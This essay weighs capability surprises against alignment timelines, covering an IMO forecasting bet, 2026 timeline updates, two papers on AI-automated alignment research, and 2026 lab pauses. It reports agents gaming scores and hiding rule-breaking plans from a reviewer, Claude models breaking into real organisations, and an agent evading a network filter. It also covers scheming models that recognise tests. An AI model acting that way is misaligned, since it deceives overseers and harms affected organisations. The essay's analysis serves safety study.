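A fast rise in capability counts as a surprise only if people had predicted a slower one, and they seldom write down such predictions. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded theirs in November 2021, as Christiano describes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put it at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced results at gold-medal level. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

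Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule an observer who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained by a factor of only about 1.1, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. One commenter thought a factor of two was far too large for a question that neither man had studied much. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to insist on it.

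Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes society on a huge scale) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in capability, from 30% to 50%. Both changes would mean expecting less time for alignment work. A hard takeoff would also shorten the time between a clear warning and a dangerous system. He did not plan to change his views about what goals AI systems would have.

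A real surprise usually makes early dates somewhat more likely without ruling out late ones, so it raises the risk less than in the example where the time left fell from ten years to five. Suppose transformative AI arrives either 15 or 30 years after the gold medal, and the rate of solving alignment is still 10% a year. If the probability of the earlier date rises from 25% to 40%, the chance that alignment is still unsolved when transformative AI arrives rises from about 9% to 12%.

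The medal was also a much bigger surprise to some people than to others. One commenter on the bet gave it a 30% chance. Another had found the prediction market at 58% and bet it down to 40%. The people who had set the market at 58% had no reason to shorten their timelines when an AI reached gold. Christiano warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, so fast progress was possible there without similar progress elsewhere.

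Other forecasters have recently shortened their timelines because of work that is more relevant to AI development. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work also moved about 1.5 years earlier.

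They gave several reasons for the change. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, which the two forecasters now thought were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace the engineers from three years to one. That part of the change rests on his judgement of how hard the job is, not on a test result. In the simple model, arriving 1.5 years earlier makes it about 16% more likely that alignment is still unsolved when the AI arrives. If arrival had been five years away, the chance would rise from 61% to 70%.

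Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where many people predict the same events, seem to have moved later while AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. In August 2025, the median date for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By late July 2026, it had moved 16 months later, to 23 August 2028, according to Metaculus' list of questions on AGI.

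But a median can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic about the pace of progress. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026, and it did not. Ruling out those dates moves the median to the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast. This is roughly halfway between the old median of April 2027 and the old upper quartile of June 2030, or around November 2028. The actual median in July 2026 was slightly earlier than this. The shift is therefore about what we should expect if forecasters had only taken into account that the system hadn't arrived yet, so it is weak evidence that progress had disappointed them.

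These forecasts are about different milestones. An AI that can replace software engineers might not meet the conditions of the Metaculus question, and neither milestone is the same as being able to cause a catastrophe. A capability surprise shortens the time left for alignment work only to the extent that the new ability helps build dangerous systems or is one those systems need. Progress in programming probably matters more than progress in school mathematics, because programmers build AI.

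### Whether AI can speed up alignment research

A capability surprise would be less worrying if the same progress also greatly sped up alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of how alignment can keep up now that models are helping to develop their successors. In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test of whether AI could do some alignment research.

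In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models. The faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model comply with harmful requests), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

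Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent searched the research literature, chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it and trained the model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score, posted the result where the other agents could read it, and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. People still chose the faults and the tests, but the agents came close to framing their own learning problems, which Etzioni proposed as a warning sign and Kokotajlo had not expected before 2030.

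The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks for each fault by taking a geometric mean. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

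According to Anthropic, the best method for each fault closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, that method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements also appeared in longer simulated conversations, and they carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

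This comparison favours the agents. They could test a method, learn from the result and try again, but the humans had to submit their ideas untested. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which will have been high by luck. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over all the human ideas for that fault. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for humans to refine.

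In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, because in future people may need weaker systems they trust to align stronger ones they don't. But Sonnet was working directly to improve results on the kind of audit that produced these figures, so its version of Opus and Anthropic's may differ more in other respects.

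### What AI help would have to achieve

The agents need a test to measure their progress, and there may be no test for the most dangerous faults. After Claude models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which agents could use in future but could not have used before anyone knew about the problem.

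Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. An agent can test hundreds of ideas for reducing sycophancy in a small model, because each test takes only thirty minutes of training. But a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days takes much longer to study. Capability researchers usually get quicker feedback, because they can see at once whether a benchmark score has gone up.

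The 41% chance that alignment is unsolved after five years with AI help holds only if AI triples the speed of alignment research and doesn't speed up capability research. If AI also triples the speed of capability research, companies will do the last two years' work in eight months. Alignment researchers will also do two years' work in those eight months, so the chance that alignment is unsolved is 61%, the same as with no AI help. If capability research becomes six times as fast and alignment research only three times, the chance rises to 67%. In this model, AI help reduces the risk only if it speeds up alignment research more than capability research.

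AI might also produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming.

The argument starts with tasks that are hard to check. Nobody can measure directly whether an advanced system would try to take over, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. People often make such judgements badly. An AI trained to win human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes its reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. Some may also be unlike any a human would make. An AI setting up a test might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

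Even research without mistakes can lead to a wrong overall conclusion. Suppose five different tests would each miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising every test, it is 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AIs to have more of these shared weaknesses than research by humans, because many copies of one model would do the work.

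In other fields, researchers can find and correct a false solution by trying it out. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the test could mean releasing a dangerous system. A false solution is also worse than none, since a company that knows it has failed to solve the problem can at least hold the system back.

False solutions could cancel most of the benefit of AI help. If five years are left and AI help triples the rate of progress in the last two, alignment will appear to be solved 59% of the time. If three in ten of these apparent solutions are wrong, the chance that alignment remains unsolved is about 58% rather than 41%, which is close to the 61% chance without AI help.

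The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults researchers can already measure, and they cite the argument about tasks that are hard to check. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents disguised plans that broke the rules to get them past the reviewer. The monitor caught these partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which future models may not do.

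AI will probably make some alignment research much faster, and a capability surprise should lead us to expect this sooner. But the evidence so far does not show that AI will speed up work as much on the problems that matter most for catastrophic risk, or that it will speed up alignment research more than capability research.

### Caution and racing

How people respond to a surprise also affects the risk. If a surprise frightened them into doubling the rate of alignment progress, from 10% to 20% a year, the chance that the alignment problem would still be unsolved after five years would be 37%, the same as after ten years at the old rate. If it made companies race and dangerous systems arrived after three years, with progress still at 10% a year, the chance would be 74%.

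Only one of the several pauses in 2026 followed mainly from news about capability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training. The pause followed both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

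After its own models broke into real organisations, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September, OpenAI paused most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its models' behavior.

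Capability still affected these decisions, because a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. But the companies mostly waited for an incident. This suggests a surprising benchmark score alone may not make companies much more cautious, although a few months at two companies is a small sample.

The pauses were also short compared with the time a surprise could remove. In the simple model, adding two weeks to five years lowers the chance of an unsolved problem from 60.7% to 60.4%. A pause could do more if the company used it to fix a weakness, such as the lack of monitoring that OpenAI discovered after the break-in. It would do less if competitors carried on, since one of them might then build the first dangerous system.

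In February 2026, Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is partly reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one get ahead.

A capability surprise could make a pause less likely just when there is less time left. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead of its rivals and finds that its safeguards are inadequate. It could stop for several months and still be ahead. If a rival then unexpectedly releases a model of the same ability, Anthropic loses its lead and its reason to think that stopping would help, even though its safeguards are no better than before. An agreement among the leading companies to pause together would avoid this problem, because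 none of them would fall behind the others by stopping.
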